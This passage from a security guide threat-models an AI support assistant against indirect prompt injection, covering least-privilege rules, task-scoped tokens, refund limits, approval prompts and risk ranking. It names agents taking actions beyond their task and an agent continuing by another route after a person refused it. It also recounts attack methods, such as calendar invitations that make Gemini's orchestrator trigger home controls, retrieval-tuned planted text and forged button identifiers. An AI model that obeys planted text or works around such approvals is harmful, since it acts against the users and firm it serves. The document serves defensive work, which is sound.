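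Defences inside the model also work less well against attacks that change the values in a legitimate tool call. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) adjusted a model's internal state as it read tool results, to make it less likely to treat them as instructions. This largely stopped planted text from making the model call an attacker's tool, but only partly stopped it from changing values. His probes could detect the model's decision to use a changed value only once it was writing that value, not while it was reading the planted text. He concludes that attacks that change values call for controls that track where each value came from.

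An attacker can corrupt a value without planting an instruction. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports on researchers who forged small facts that agents rely on, such as an email's sender or a button's identifier. In one attack, a planted product review reused a real button's identifier, causing a browser agent to click "Buy Now" instead of "Read More". Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text does little to prevent such attacks, because the agent is still doing the user's task.

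Output that another program runs as code is the easiest of these problems to fix. If the assistant copies an order number from a customer's email into a database query, an attacker can use the email for ordinary SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this because the text is going into a database, not a language model. The answer page can escape special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them as a script. Developers can also start one fixed program directly and pass it the model's text as an argument, instead of sending the text to a shell, which could run it as commands.

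These fixes work only if the developer wrote the query or command and the model just fills in a value. If the model writes the whole SQL query, there is no template to protect, so the firm should give the model a database account that can read only the tables it needs.

A list of approved programs can also fail to restrict an agent if one of those programs can run other commands. Cyber Security News describes a flaw that Pillar Security found in automation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a public code project. Google had restricted an agent to two programs for managing code, git and gh. But git can run scripts, so an attacker could use it to run any command. A stranger who opened an issue on the project's public page might have been able to steal its credentials. Google confirmed the findings and hardened the project.

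OWASP lists unwanted tool calls and changed values under excessive agency, and output that runs as code under improper output handling. This distinction helps a team decide which component to repair. Escaping special characters won't stop an unwanted €200 refund, because the request is well formed. An assistant that only writes answers can still include a script in one, so removing all its tools won't protect the browser.

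### The least trusted text

An action should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text that could have influenced it. This objective covers both unwanted calls and changed values. David C quotes a similar rule about access rights from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party".

The firm's map already contains what the team needs to apply this rule. Let $W$ be everyone who can write to anything in the context, and let $A(w)$ be the actions that person $w$ may cause on their own authority. The assistant may take an action $a$ only if

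$$a \in \bigcap_{w \in W} A(w).$$

In other words, everyone who could have influenced the action must have the right to cause it.

Suppose a support agent asks the assistant to deal with a return. The context contains the agent's question, the returns page and the customer's email. The agent may issue refunds. The owner of the returns page already decides the refund conditions, so the firm can reasonably let her issue refunds too, if no other wiki editor can change the page. The customer may request a refund but not issue one. While the customer's email is in the context, the assistant may therefore do only what the customer could do through a form on the firm's website, which is to file a request.

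Ordinary code can then decide whether to issue the refund. It looks up the order in the firm's own records and checks that the order belongs to this customer, that the warehouse has logged the return, and that nobody has already refunded it. It takes the amount from the recorded price and sends the money to the card used for the purchase. None of these facts comes from the email, so the email can at most start a request that the customer could have started anyway. If the case needs judgement, such as when the coat came back damaged, the code passes it to the support agent.

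The sender may not be the customer, since anyone can type a customer's name at the bottom of an email. The code should match the request to an account through a login or a message to the address on file. Sending refunds only to the original card also helps, because an impostor who gets one approved receives nothing.

The rule's main drawback is that it makes the assistant less convenient. Much of the appeal of an assistant with tools is that it can read a stranger's message and act on it, and the rule forbids this wherever the firm can't write a reliable check in code. Some architectures recover some convenience by choosing the tools before the model reads the message, although the message may still influence the values passed to them. The rule also has to cover notes in memory and text from earlier in the conversation, because planted text can still be in the context when the user makes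 a later request.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

The payment service receives a request and a credential, but nothing that identifies the email that prompted the request. What an attacker can do therefore depends on whose authority the credential carries.

An assistant that uses a service account has the same rights no matter who asks. Any of the 2,000 staff, even a warehouse worker with no right to issue refunds, could trigger a refund on any order by asking a question that retrieves the planted email. The payment log would show only that the assistant made the payment.

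The assistant can instead use the rights of the employee who asked. The warehouse worker's question can then no longer lead to a refund. A support agent's question still can, because the assistant acts on the email with the support agent's rights. The Hacker News (2025) reports this problem in ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows. By default, its AI agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, not those of the person who planted the text. AppOmni, the security company that found the problem, used planted text to make a harmless-looking AI agent recruit more powerful ones for a malicious task. ServiceNow answered that the system worked as designed. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation, warned customers and left the feature on by default.

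A token limited to one task gives an attacker the least access. When a support agent opens a case about an €80 coat, ordinary code can issue a token that allows one refund on that order, for at most €80, within the next hour. The code must take the order number from the case on the agent's screen, not from the model, because the email could influence which order the model chose.

| Authority | Whose question can set off a refund | Worst result of one planted email |
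|---|---|---|
| Service account | Any employee's | Repeated refunds of up to €200 on any order |
| The user's own rights | A support agent's | Repeated refunds of up to €200 on any order that the agent may refund |
| Token for one task | That of the agent with the case open | One refund of €80 on one order |

A team can fill in the last column without inventing clever prompts. David C advises assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools, so the team only has to ask what an attacker could do with the credential. In the Google case, the machine that ran the agent held a long-lived access token and service-account credentials. A token that expired after one task would have been much less useful to an attacker.

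Meta's support assistant failed in a simpler way. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026 that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account during a password reset. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the assistant did this without a verification check, and the attacker could then set a new password. The Decoder lists the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the accounts taken.

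The attackers typed their requests themselves, so this was a confused deputy attack without indirect injection. The least-trusted-text rule still works here. A stranger may not change the email address on somebody else's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's request may not change it either. The obvious safeguard would be for the account system to require proof of ownership, such as a code sent to the existing address, before accepting any change from the assistant. VPNCentral's *Hackers Tricked Meta’s AI Support Bot Into Hijacking Instagram Accounts* notes that Meta said it had resolved the issue but published no detailed technical explanation, so it is unclear exactly which protections failed.

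### Limiting the loss

Even careful checks can have mistakes in them, so the firm also needs a limit that holds when everything else has failed. The payment service already rejects any refund over €200. If it also stops after 20 refunds a day, the most the firm can lose through the refund tool is

$$20 \times €200 = €4{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

Without the daily limit, the loss grows with every refund the attacker can trigger. The limit caps the loss even from attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker manipulated the model.

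The payment service has to count refunds across the whole firm. If it allowed 20 a day for each employee, and 50 support agents used the assistant, the ceiling would be €200,000 a day instead of €4,000. The firm also has to notice the loss, because even €4,000 a day comes to €120,000 over a 30-day month. A finance team that compares refunds with returned goods every morning could stop the attack after a day or two.

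An attacker could use up all 20 refunds by nine in the morning and leave genuine customers waiting. The payment service should therefore send further requests to a person instead of rejecting them. The firm can set the limit a little above its usual number of automatic refunds, so that staff rarely have to handle extra requests.

Limits work well for money because small losses add up to a large one. They help much less when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a contract or handing over an account.

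### Attacks through a calendar invitation

Harms that can't be measured in money need a different scale. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, built one for Google's Gemini assistants by adapting a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each threat's impact on the user's finances, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four ratings. To estimate likelihood, they scored how easy the attack was from 0 to 3 on six factors (equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user had to do) and averaged the scores. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

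The attacker needed a laptop (3), ordinary computing skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a victim who asked a common question (2). The scores average 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

In most of the attacks, the researchers put text in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the orchestrator, the model that plans the work and calls other agents. Google allowed only the orchestrator to launch agents, so a compromised calendar agent could not open a window in the home by itself. The researchers got round this by using the planted text to instruct the orchestrator to wait. When the user next replied with something as ordinary as "thanks", the orchestrator called the agent that controls the home.

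Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios, then estimated how far a set of defences would reduce each risk:

| Original risk | Scenarios | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on a boiler, controlling lights, locating the user | Low |
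| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

The researchers ran most of these attacks on their own accounts. They took the disinformation case from earlier work, and cited their successful email theft as evidence that the worm was possible. They report that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%.

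The ratings are a good guide to what an attacker could do to a person at home, but a company should not copy them. Disinformation ranks last because the study counts only its effect on the user's state of mind, yet a false account number could cost the firm far more than a boiler left on.

The estimates for the defended system are also fragile. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would need special hardware, expert skills, inside knowledge and several months. This lowers the average likelihood to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If the attacker needed only a few weeks, the average would be 1.33, and the four critical threats would be rated high instead of medium. The scores are based on reasoning, not on tests of attacks against a defended system.

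The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It said it then tested the defences against the original prompts and many variations. The confirmations matter most for connected systems, because they are meant to stop an action even after the planted text has altered the model's behaviour.

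### What a person can approve

A confirmation prompt is useful only if the person can tell a bad request from a good one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the usual prompt makes this impossible. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would need to see the earlier steps to know that the report contains data they said not to send.

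Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
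| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly seems to help, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating it could have led to anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either kind of prompt.

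Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. If each decision were independent, an attacker who got four such requests to a reviewer would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one approved. The rate at a real company could be lower, because support agents know their own orders. It could also be higher, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, while a reviewer who has just approved two hundred genuine refunds has little reason to expect the next one to be false.

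*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found similar behaviour among people without software backgrounds. Participants who approved a simulated agent's actions one at a time let through 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). Other participants could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they blocked even fewer of the unwanted actions. The simulated agent overstepped without any planted text, so the study measures how people approve actions, not how well injection works. It suggests that the firm should write the refund rules itself rather than leave them to each employee.

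Frequent prompts make careful reading less likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had switched approvals off, and some of those users faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompts showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line. An employee who has to keep working will soon learn to click "yes" to those. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, so the firm shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as a reason to relax its checks.

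At the firm, a useful prompt for a refund would follow the design principles that Hossain and colleagues propose. It would quote the relevant line of the returns policy and give the exact order, amount and receiving card. It would then state the whole effect, such as "This is the second refund on an €80 order and brings the total to €160." It would also link to the order record and the customer's email, and flag any missing record. Ordinary code has to fill in these facts. The coding assistants in The Hacker News' report explained their reasoning to the user, but they based it on facts that the attacker had forged.

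The payment service must then carry out exactly what the support agent approved, and ask again if any value changes. The system must enforce refusals just as strictly. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the AI agent continue by another route, and was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. If a support agent refuses a refund, the code should block every refund on that order until a person reopens the case, so that the assistant can't try a smaller amount.

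Ordinary code can take over many of these decisions. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that recorded where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or lacked enough evidence. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. This test was separate from the one with volunteers, so the figures can't be used to compare code with people. They still give the firm a reason to let code reject what it can and ask people only about the rest.

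For an action that someone can easily undo, such as adding a label to a support ticket, the assistant can act first and offer an "undo" button. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it. This saves the prompts for actions that nobody can take back:

- sending a message outside the firm
- paying a refund that the code could not verify
- paying a new bank account
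- deleting the only copy of a record
- changing who can log in to an account or recover it

For email, the firm can go further and have the employee send each message. Microsoft describes this arrangement in Outlook, where Copilot drafts a message but the user has to approve and send it. Employees could still send a bad draft without reading it, but an attacker could no longer use planted text to send a thousand emails overnight. Changes to a supplier's bank details need more than an approval click, because the person approving them may be unable to tell whether the new account number is genuine. Someone in finance should phone the supplier on a number already in the register, never one supplied by the assistant.

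## Writing security objectives and ranking the threats

The firm now has a long list of rules, from who may read the salary file to who may change a supplier's bank details. Most of them don't specify an attacker or a pass mark, so a tester couldn't yet tell whether the assistant meets them. The firm also can't implement them all at once. The team therefore has to write each rule as an objective and then decide which to work on first.

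### The five parts of an objective

A security objective states the asset, the attacker, the outcome that must not happen, how strict the requirement is, and what evidence would show that the assistant meets it. The team should describe the attacker by access, such as "anyone who can email the support mailbox", so that a tester knows where to plant text. Agreeing on the evidence in advance stops the team from choosing a pass mark that the finished assistant happens to reach.

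Here are six objectives for the firm, two for each class of harm:

| Class | Asset | Attacker | What must not happen | Strictness | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Restricted files | An employee who is not on the file's list of readers | Text from the file enters the context of that employee's question | Invariant | Searches from test accounts return no forbidden passage |
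| Confidentiality | All internal files and mail | Anyone who can write to the corpus | Their text leaves the firm without a person approving the message and the recipient | Invariant | A test program that replaces the model and always tries to leak gets nothing out |
| Integrity | Suppliers' account numbers | Anyone outside the finance team | The assistant shows a number that is not in the supplier register | Invariant | The same test program cannot put another number on the page |
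| Integrity | Supplier comparisons | A supplier | The supplier's planted text changes which supplier comes first | Rate target: at most 5% of comparisons | Comparisons with and without text that testers may revise |
| Connected systems | Refund money | Anyone who can write to the context | The payment service pays a refund that neither the firm's records nor a support agent has approved | Invariant | Requests sent straight to the payment service fail |
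| Connected systems | Support agents' judgement | An outside sender | Planted text puts a false refund case in front of an agent | Rate target: at most 2% of planted emails | Repeated attempts by testers who may revise their text |

An invariant is a security objective that must hold in every run, and ordinary code outside the model enforces it. A rate target allows failures up to a stated frequency, and the team measures how often they occur by testing. To choose between them, the team can ask whether the firm could accept a single failure and whether code can recognise the forbidden outcome without understanding the text. An objective enforced only by an instruction to the model is a rate target, even if the document calls it an invariant.

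The firm can't accept even one failure of either confidentiality objective, because it can't undo the leak once a warehouse worker has read a colleague's salary or a contract has reached a stranger's server. Code can prevent both failures by comparing identities with lists of permitted readers. The wording of the objectives has to match what the code does. If the answer page shows links copied from retrieved documents, the firm must either remove the links or write the small leak they allow into the objective as an exception.

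Account numbers also get an invariant, because a payment to a thief's account may be impossible to recover and code can copy the right number from the register. The firm could easily survive a single false refund, which costs at most €200, but the payment service can check the firm's records with little effort, so there is no reason to accept a weaker objective.

No program can tell whether a comparison of three suppliers is fair, so an invariant requiring fairness could not be enforced. A slanted comparison is also easier to correct, because the buyer still sees the prices and terms before ordering. The 5% limit is the amount of steering the purchasing team is willing to accept.

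Code can't filter out the false refund cases, because they are the ones it could not decide and passed to a support agent. Agents will catch most of them. If 2% of planted emails produce a false case and agents approve 24% of those, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, about one planted email in 200 leads to an unwarranted refund.

### Impact or expected loss

Security teams usually score each threat for severity and likelihood and then combine the scores, as Nassi and colleagues did with their grid for Gemini. If severity is an amount of money and likelihood is a yearly frequency, multiplying them gives the expected loss, or the long-run average cost per year.

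Microsoft argued in February 2026 that multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product, yet its low probability shrinks the combined score, which gives the team an excuse to dismiss a severe threat. Microsoft instead uses impact alone to set priority, so severe threats get attention however rare they are. Every threat still needs a response plan, and likelihood shapes that plan, since people can review rare failures but frequent ones need automatic controls.

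The mistake in Microsoft's example is partly a confusion between the chance of failure per interaction and the number of failures per day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a product with three billion interactions a day would have 3,000 such failures daily. A team that multiplied the loss per failure by 3,000 instead of by one in a million would rank the threat near the top. The same correction matters at a smaller scale. If each of the firm's 2,000 staff asks ten questions on each of 250 working days, the assistant answers five million questions a year, and a one-in-a-million failure happens about five times.

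The argument is stronger when nobody knows the likelihood, because a team under pressure can always guess low. The advice about responses needs care, though, because a person who reviews a rare leak afterwards can't undo it. For confidential files, the review has to happen before anything leaves the firm.

There is a good case for ranking threats by expected loss when money is short. Suppose the firm has €8,000 left this year, enough for one of two controls. The first keeps suppliers' brochures out of comparisons. Slanted comparisons cost the firm €500 on each of 40 purchases a year, or €20,000, and the control would halve that, saving €10,000. The second closes a channel through which a confidential contract could leak. A leak would cost €500,000, and the team guesses that the chance is one in a hundred each year, so the expected loss is €5,000 a year. Ranking by impact would lead the firm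 to close the channel, but ranking by expected loss would lead it to choose the brochure control, because closing the channel saves at most €5,000 a year.

If those figures are right, the firm should deal with the brochures first. Ranking by expected loss takes account of small losses that add up, and it shows when a control costs more than it saves. A team that looked only at impact could spend its whole budget slightly reducing the chance of an already unlikely disaster. But if the chance of a leak is one in ten, the expected loss is €50,000 and the order reverses. To use this method, the team needs evidence good enough to tell one in a hundred from one in ten.

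### How common planted text is

The most systematic count comes from the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of one month's Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. Their headline total of roughly 15,300 also includes injections found by querying two other search services, so it can't be turned into a rate.

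Site owners wrote about four in five of these injections, often to spoil the output of programs that copy their pages or to forbid reuse of their content. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract secrets, but they were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, so they should concern a firm with a support mailbox.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes similar searches of several editions of the same archive, which found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very low base. It also saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, found the same templates on several domains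 and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

Both searches started from known phrases, so they would miss injections in unusual wording and planted text that only states a falsehood. They also covered few pages that require a login. The figures are therefore lower bounds for the web. They are a poor guide to a company's mailbox, because someone who emails a support desk has chosen a target that pays refunds, whereas an injection on a web page reaches any program that happens to read it. At the web rate of eight in a million, the firm's 60,000 support emails a year would include one injection every two years. The firm instead assumes 60 injections a year, or one email in a thousand. That is more than a hundred times the web rate, and no published count supports it.

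### Whether the assistant retrieves it

A planted email can affect the assistant only if the search returns it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put a single planted text into each of 11 public document collections and asked ordinary questions. When the text contained only the attacker's instruction, the search never returned it. When they added a short prefix tuned to the question, the text ranked in the top five results almost every time in most collections. Tuning the prefix cost as little as $0.21 per question and required only ordinary paid access to the embedding model.

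The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack's success. The attack failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the question, which is another reason to expect trouble with questions about obscure suppliers. The attack also depended on knowing which embedding model the target used. Prefixes tuned on a small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, but prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. An attacker can make a good guess at which embedding model the firm uses, so not publishing it helps only a little.

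Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests in which the user asks about the latest email, because such a question guarantees that the assistant will read the attacker's text. But support staff routinely ask for summaries of particular customer messages. If an attacker wrote the message, the assistant will retrieve it even if the attacker has not tuned the text for retrieval. The firm should therefore treat retrieval as nearly certain when employees ask about a particular email, and as a real obstacle for unskilled attackers only when employees ask general questions.

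### Whether the model follows it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would follow injections found on real pages when asked to summarise the page. When given plain text, the models followed the injections 3.9% of the time, and the smaller models did so 8% of the time. When the page's structure was kept, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, because the markup showed that the text had been hidden from human readers. Some of this drop occurred because the original markup was often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer in a fifth to a quarter of the runs that used it. In a retrieval system, an indexing program that reduces documents to plain text also removes the markup that shows which text was hidden.

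Nobody had tuned those injections against the models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to do that. Entrants had to make an agent take a harmful action, and usually also had to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with government institutes and several of the companies whose models it tested.

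Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound because entrants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Entrants did have that advantage, but the averages also include beginners' attempts and abandoned first drafts, so a skilled attacker could do considerably better than the average.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With up to 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran this comparison and sells the model that did best, so a buyer should want someone else to repeat it, but the tenfold gap at 15 attempts is large enough to affect which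 model the firm rents.

Defences added around a model can perform far worse when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who want forbidden content. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for the majority. Two defences that reword the prompt let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed test set, but more than 95% once the attacker's software could revise the attack text.

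### Why the figures differ

The published rates for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, depend heavily on the test. Besides the competition result, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from another Gray Swan test, and there are also figures from a browser test by Anthropic.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
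| Attacks on a browser agent, with added safeguards | 1.4% |
| One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Attacks on a browser agent, model alone | 8.0% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |

Attack success rates vary partly because the attackers differ. An average over hundreds of volunteers will be lower than the rate for one attack known to be strong. The way successes are counted also matters, because the success rate per attempt is not the same as the chance of at least one success across several attempts. Safeguards outside the model lower the rate too, and a competition that requires attacks to be concealed will record fewer successes than a test that ignores concealment.

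Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat points out that the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 varied by a factor of ten between the kinds of work Anthropic tested, and were much worse for browsing than for coding. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's own coding test of the same model, without safeguards, at least one attack worked in 13 of 40 scenarios. None of these settings is a support desk with a mailbox and a refund tool, so the firm can't use any of these results as its own rate.

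A team that sets a target for the attack success rate therefore has to state which attacker it assumes and how many attempts that attacker gets. If a stranger sends the same text to thousands of companies, the attack resembles the injections found on the web, and the team can reasonably assume a success rate of a few per cent. Someone who wants a particular contract from a particular firm resembles the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study. For outcomes that would attract such a person, the team should assume that the model will eventually follow the planted instructions.

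### Repeated attempts

Small rates add up over a year. If each planted email succeeds with probability $s$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ emails succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-s)^n.$$

With the firm's assumed 60 planted emails a year and an assumed success rate of 2%, this gives $1-0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. The firm should expect about 1.2 successes a year. Because both inputs are assumptions, the team should see how the answer changes with them:

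| Planted emails a year | 0.2% succeed | 2% succeed | 8% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 11% | 39% |
| 60 | 11% | 70% | 99% |
| 600 | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The team can also work backwards from the risk it will tolerate. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 5% with 60 planted emails, it needs fewer than about one in 1,170 such emails to succeed. That rate is very hard to reach by training alone, and confirming that the assistant meets it would take thousands of test runs.

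Real attempts aren't independent. If someone sends the same email 60 times and it fails the first time, it will probably keep failing, so the yearly chance of at least one success is well below 70%. If it works the first time, it may work dozens of times. Test results cluster in the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 3.1% success rate per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success after 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 20%, because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed in others. A firm whose assistant resembles one of the more vulnerable scenarios is at much greater risk than the average suggests.

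An attacker who learns from each failure breaks the assumption in the other direction, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually lack the advantages its tests allow, since they don't know the target system and repeated attempts may give them away. The outside sender also can't see the assistant's answers, and learns that an attack worked only if a refund arrives or a server receives data. Closing the outbound channels therefore deprives the attacker of feedback as well as documents, but the attacker can still rent the same model and practise on it.

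### Ranking the six objectives

The team can use this evidence to estimate the expected loss from the leaked contract. If all 60 planted emails tried to steal it and each had a 2% chance of succeeding, the yearly probability of a leak would be 70% and the expected loss about €350,000. If the emails had the same mix of purposes as the injections on the web, where 13 in 15,387 sought secrets, the firm would face one attempted theft every twenty years. The yearly probability would then be 0.1% and the expected loss about €500. Both assumptions are defensible, but the expected losses differ by a factor of 700.

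The firm can't rank a threat that uncertain by expected loss, so Microsoft's rule is better for losses that the firm could not undo or afford. The firm should use expected loss for all other threats, because the stakes are small enough for it to correct a bad estimate after a few months of records. It can still rank the severe threats by likelihood.

| Priority | Objective | Worst result of one failure | Likelihood if only the model prevented it | Response |
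|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restricted files | Staff learn secrets for good | Near certain, since any employee can ask | Enforce in code before launch |
| 2 | Text leaving the firm | Perhaps €500,000 | 0.1% to 70% a year | Enforce in code before launch |
| 3 | Account numbers | One supplier payment | Unknown, but a false claim is enough | Enforce in code before launch |
| 4 | Refund money | €200 | About one a year | Enforce in code before launch, because it is cheap |
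| 5 | Supplier comparisons | One poor purchase | Frequent | Measure, and remove brochures if the rate exceeds 5% |
| 6 | False refund cases | €200, if the agent approves | About one a year | Measure, and rely on agents to reject most |

The restricted files come first because exposing them requires no attacker skill, since an employee only has to ask about pay. The account numbers would rank higher if the firm made very large single payments, so another company can't simply copy this order.

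Quick fixes can be worth making early. Blocking outside images may take only an afternoon, so the firm should do it at once even if the threat it addresses ranks tenth. The firm can use the ranking to settle disagreements over work that takes a lot of effort or competes for the same people.

### When objectives conflict

Adding sources makes answers more complete but also lets more attackers influence them. If an employee asks whether a product has a fault, the support mailbox may hold twenty genuine reports that nobody has copied to the wiki. It may also hold twenty emails from a competitor pretending to be customers. The firm can choose which sources to use for each kind of question. It might include the mailbox for questions about customers' experiences, under a heading that says the statements come from unverified emails.

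Strict permissions can also hide a document that corrects a false one. Suppose a supplier claims in emails that its ladders meet a safety standard, but a restricted legal file shows that the supplier has lost its certificate. A warehouse manager who asks about the ladders will receive only the supplier's claim, so the answer will be false and dangerous even though the permission filter worked correctly.

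The same effect weakens the voting defence described earlier. Seven honest passages can withstand three planted ones, but if the employee is allowed to open only three of the seven, the vote can withstand only one planted passage.

The legal department should publish a short notice that all staff can read, telling them not to order the ladders and to call a named lawyer. The notice reveals that a problem exists, and the legal file's owner has decided that safety justifies this. Letting the assistant read the file and pass on a hint would be a poor fix, since an employee could learn the rest by asking a series of careful questions.

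Keeping evidence also conflicts with confidentiality. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so that investigators can trace a harmful action to the text that caused it, but those logs also contain confidential text. The firm can reduce the danger by logging document identifiers instead of full text, but someone may change or delete a document before investigators read it. When the assistant uses the mailbox to answer a question, the firm might keep the full text for 30 days and let only two investigators read it.

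When an invariant conflicts with a rate target, the invariant should take priority, because the firm has decided that it can't tolerate even one violation of it. If two invariants conflict, ranking them won't help, and the team has to change the feature so that both can hold.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after the firm has built every control it can afford, and a named person who answers for the asset should decide whether to accept it. The finance director can accept a risk to the money held for refunds, and the head of human resources can accept one to the salary file. The developers shouldn't accept either risk, because their deadline depends on the answer. The security engineer shouldn't either, because they supply the estimate but don't bear the loss. If one failure would harm two assets, both owners have to agree to accept the risk.

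The owner needs to see consequences, not just attack success rates. On the same figures, a model that resists 98% of attacks still allows about one false refund case a year. The record might read: "The head of support accepts that planted emails may put about one false refund case a year in front of an agent, at a cost of up to €200 each. This acceptance lasts for six months, or until the firm changes the model, the sources or the tools." It needs an expiry date because the evidence goes out of date quickly. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, and a change of supplier could raise it just as sharply.

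An owner can properly accept the risk of losing the firm's own money, but accepting a risk on behalf of other people is much harder to defend. The employees whose salaries might leak, and the customers whose emails sit in the mailbox, have had no say in the decision and gain little from the assistant. This is a further reason to protect their data with invariants, even where the expected loss alone would not justify them.

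The firm should not build a feature if one failure would be intolerable and no code can prevent it, if no owner will sign off on the feature, or if the necessary controls would remove what made it useful. For example, if the finance team had the assistant read suppliers' emails and update their bank details automatically, one false update could send a six-figure payment to a thief. Neither code nor a person asked only to click "approve" can tell a genuine request from a forged one by reading it.

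Clerks read the same emails today, and fraudsters sometimes fool them too. Rejecting the feature leaves that risk in place, so the firm should compare the assistant with the clerks and not with perfection. A clerk handles one request at a time, can notice that a message is odd, and already has to phone the supplier before changing anything. The automatic version would save time mainly by skipping the phone call, which is the only step that reliably stops the fraud. A narrower feature could find the supplier's entry in the register and show the clerk the phone number, with no permission to change the account, and would keep most of the benefit.

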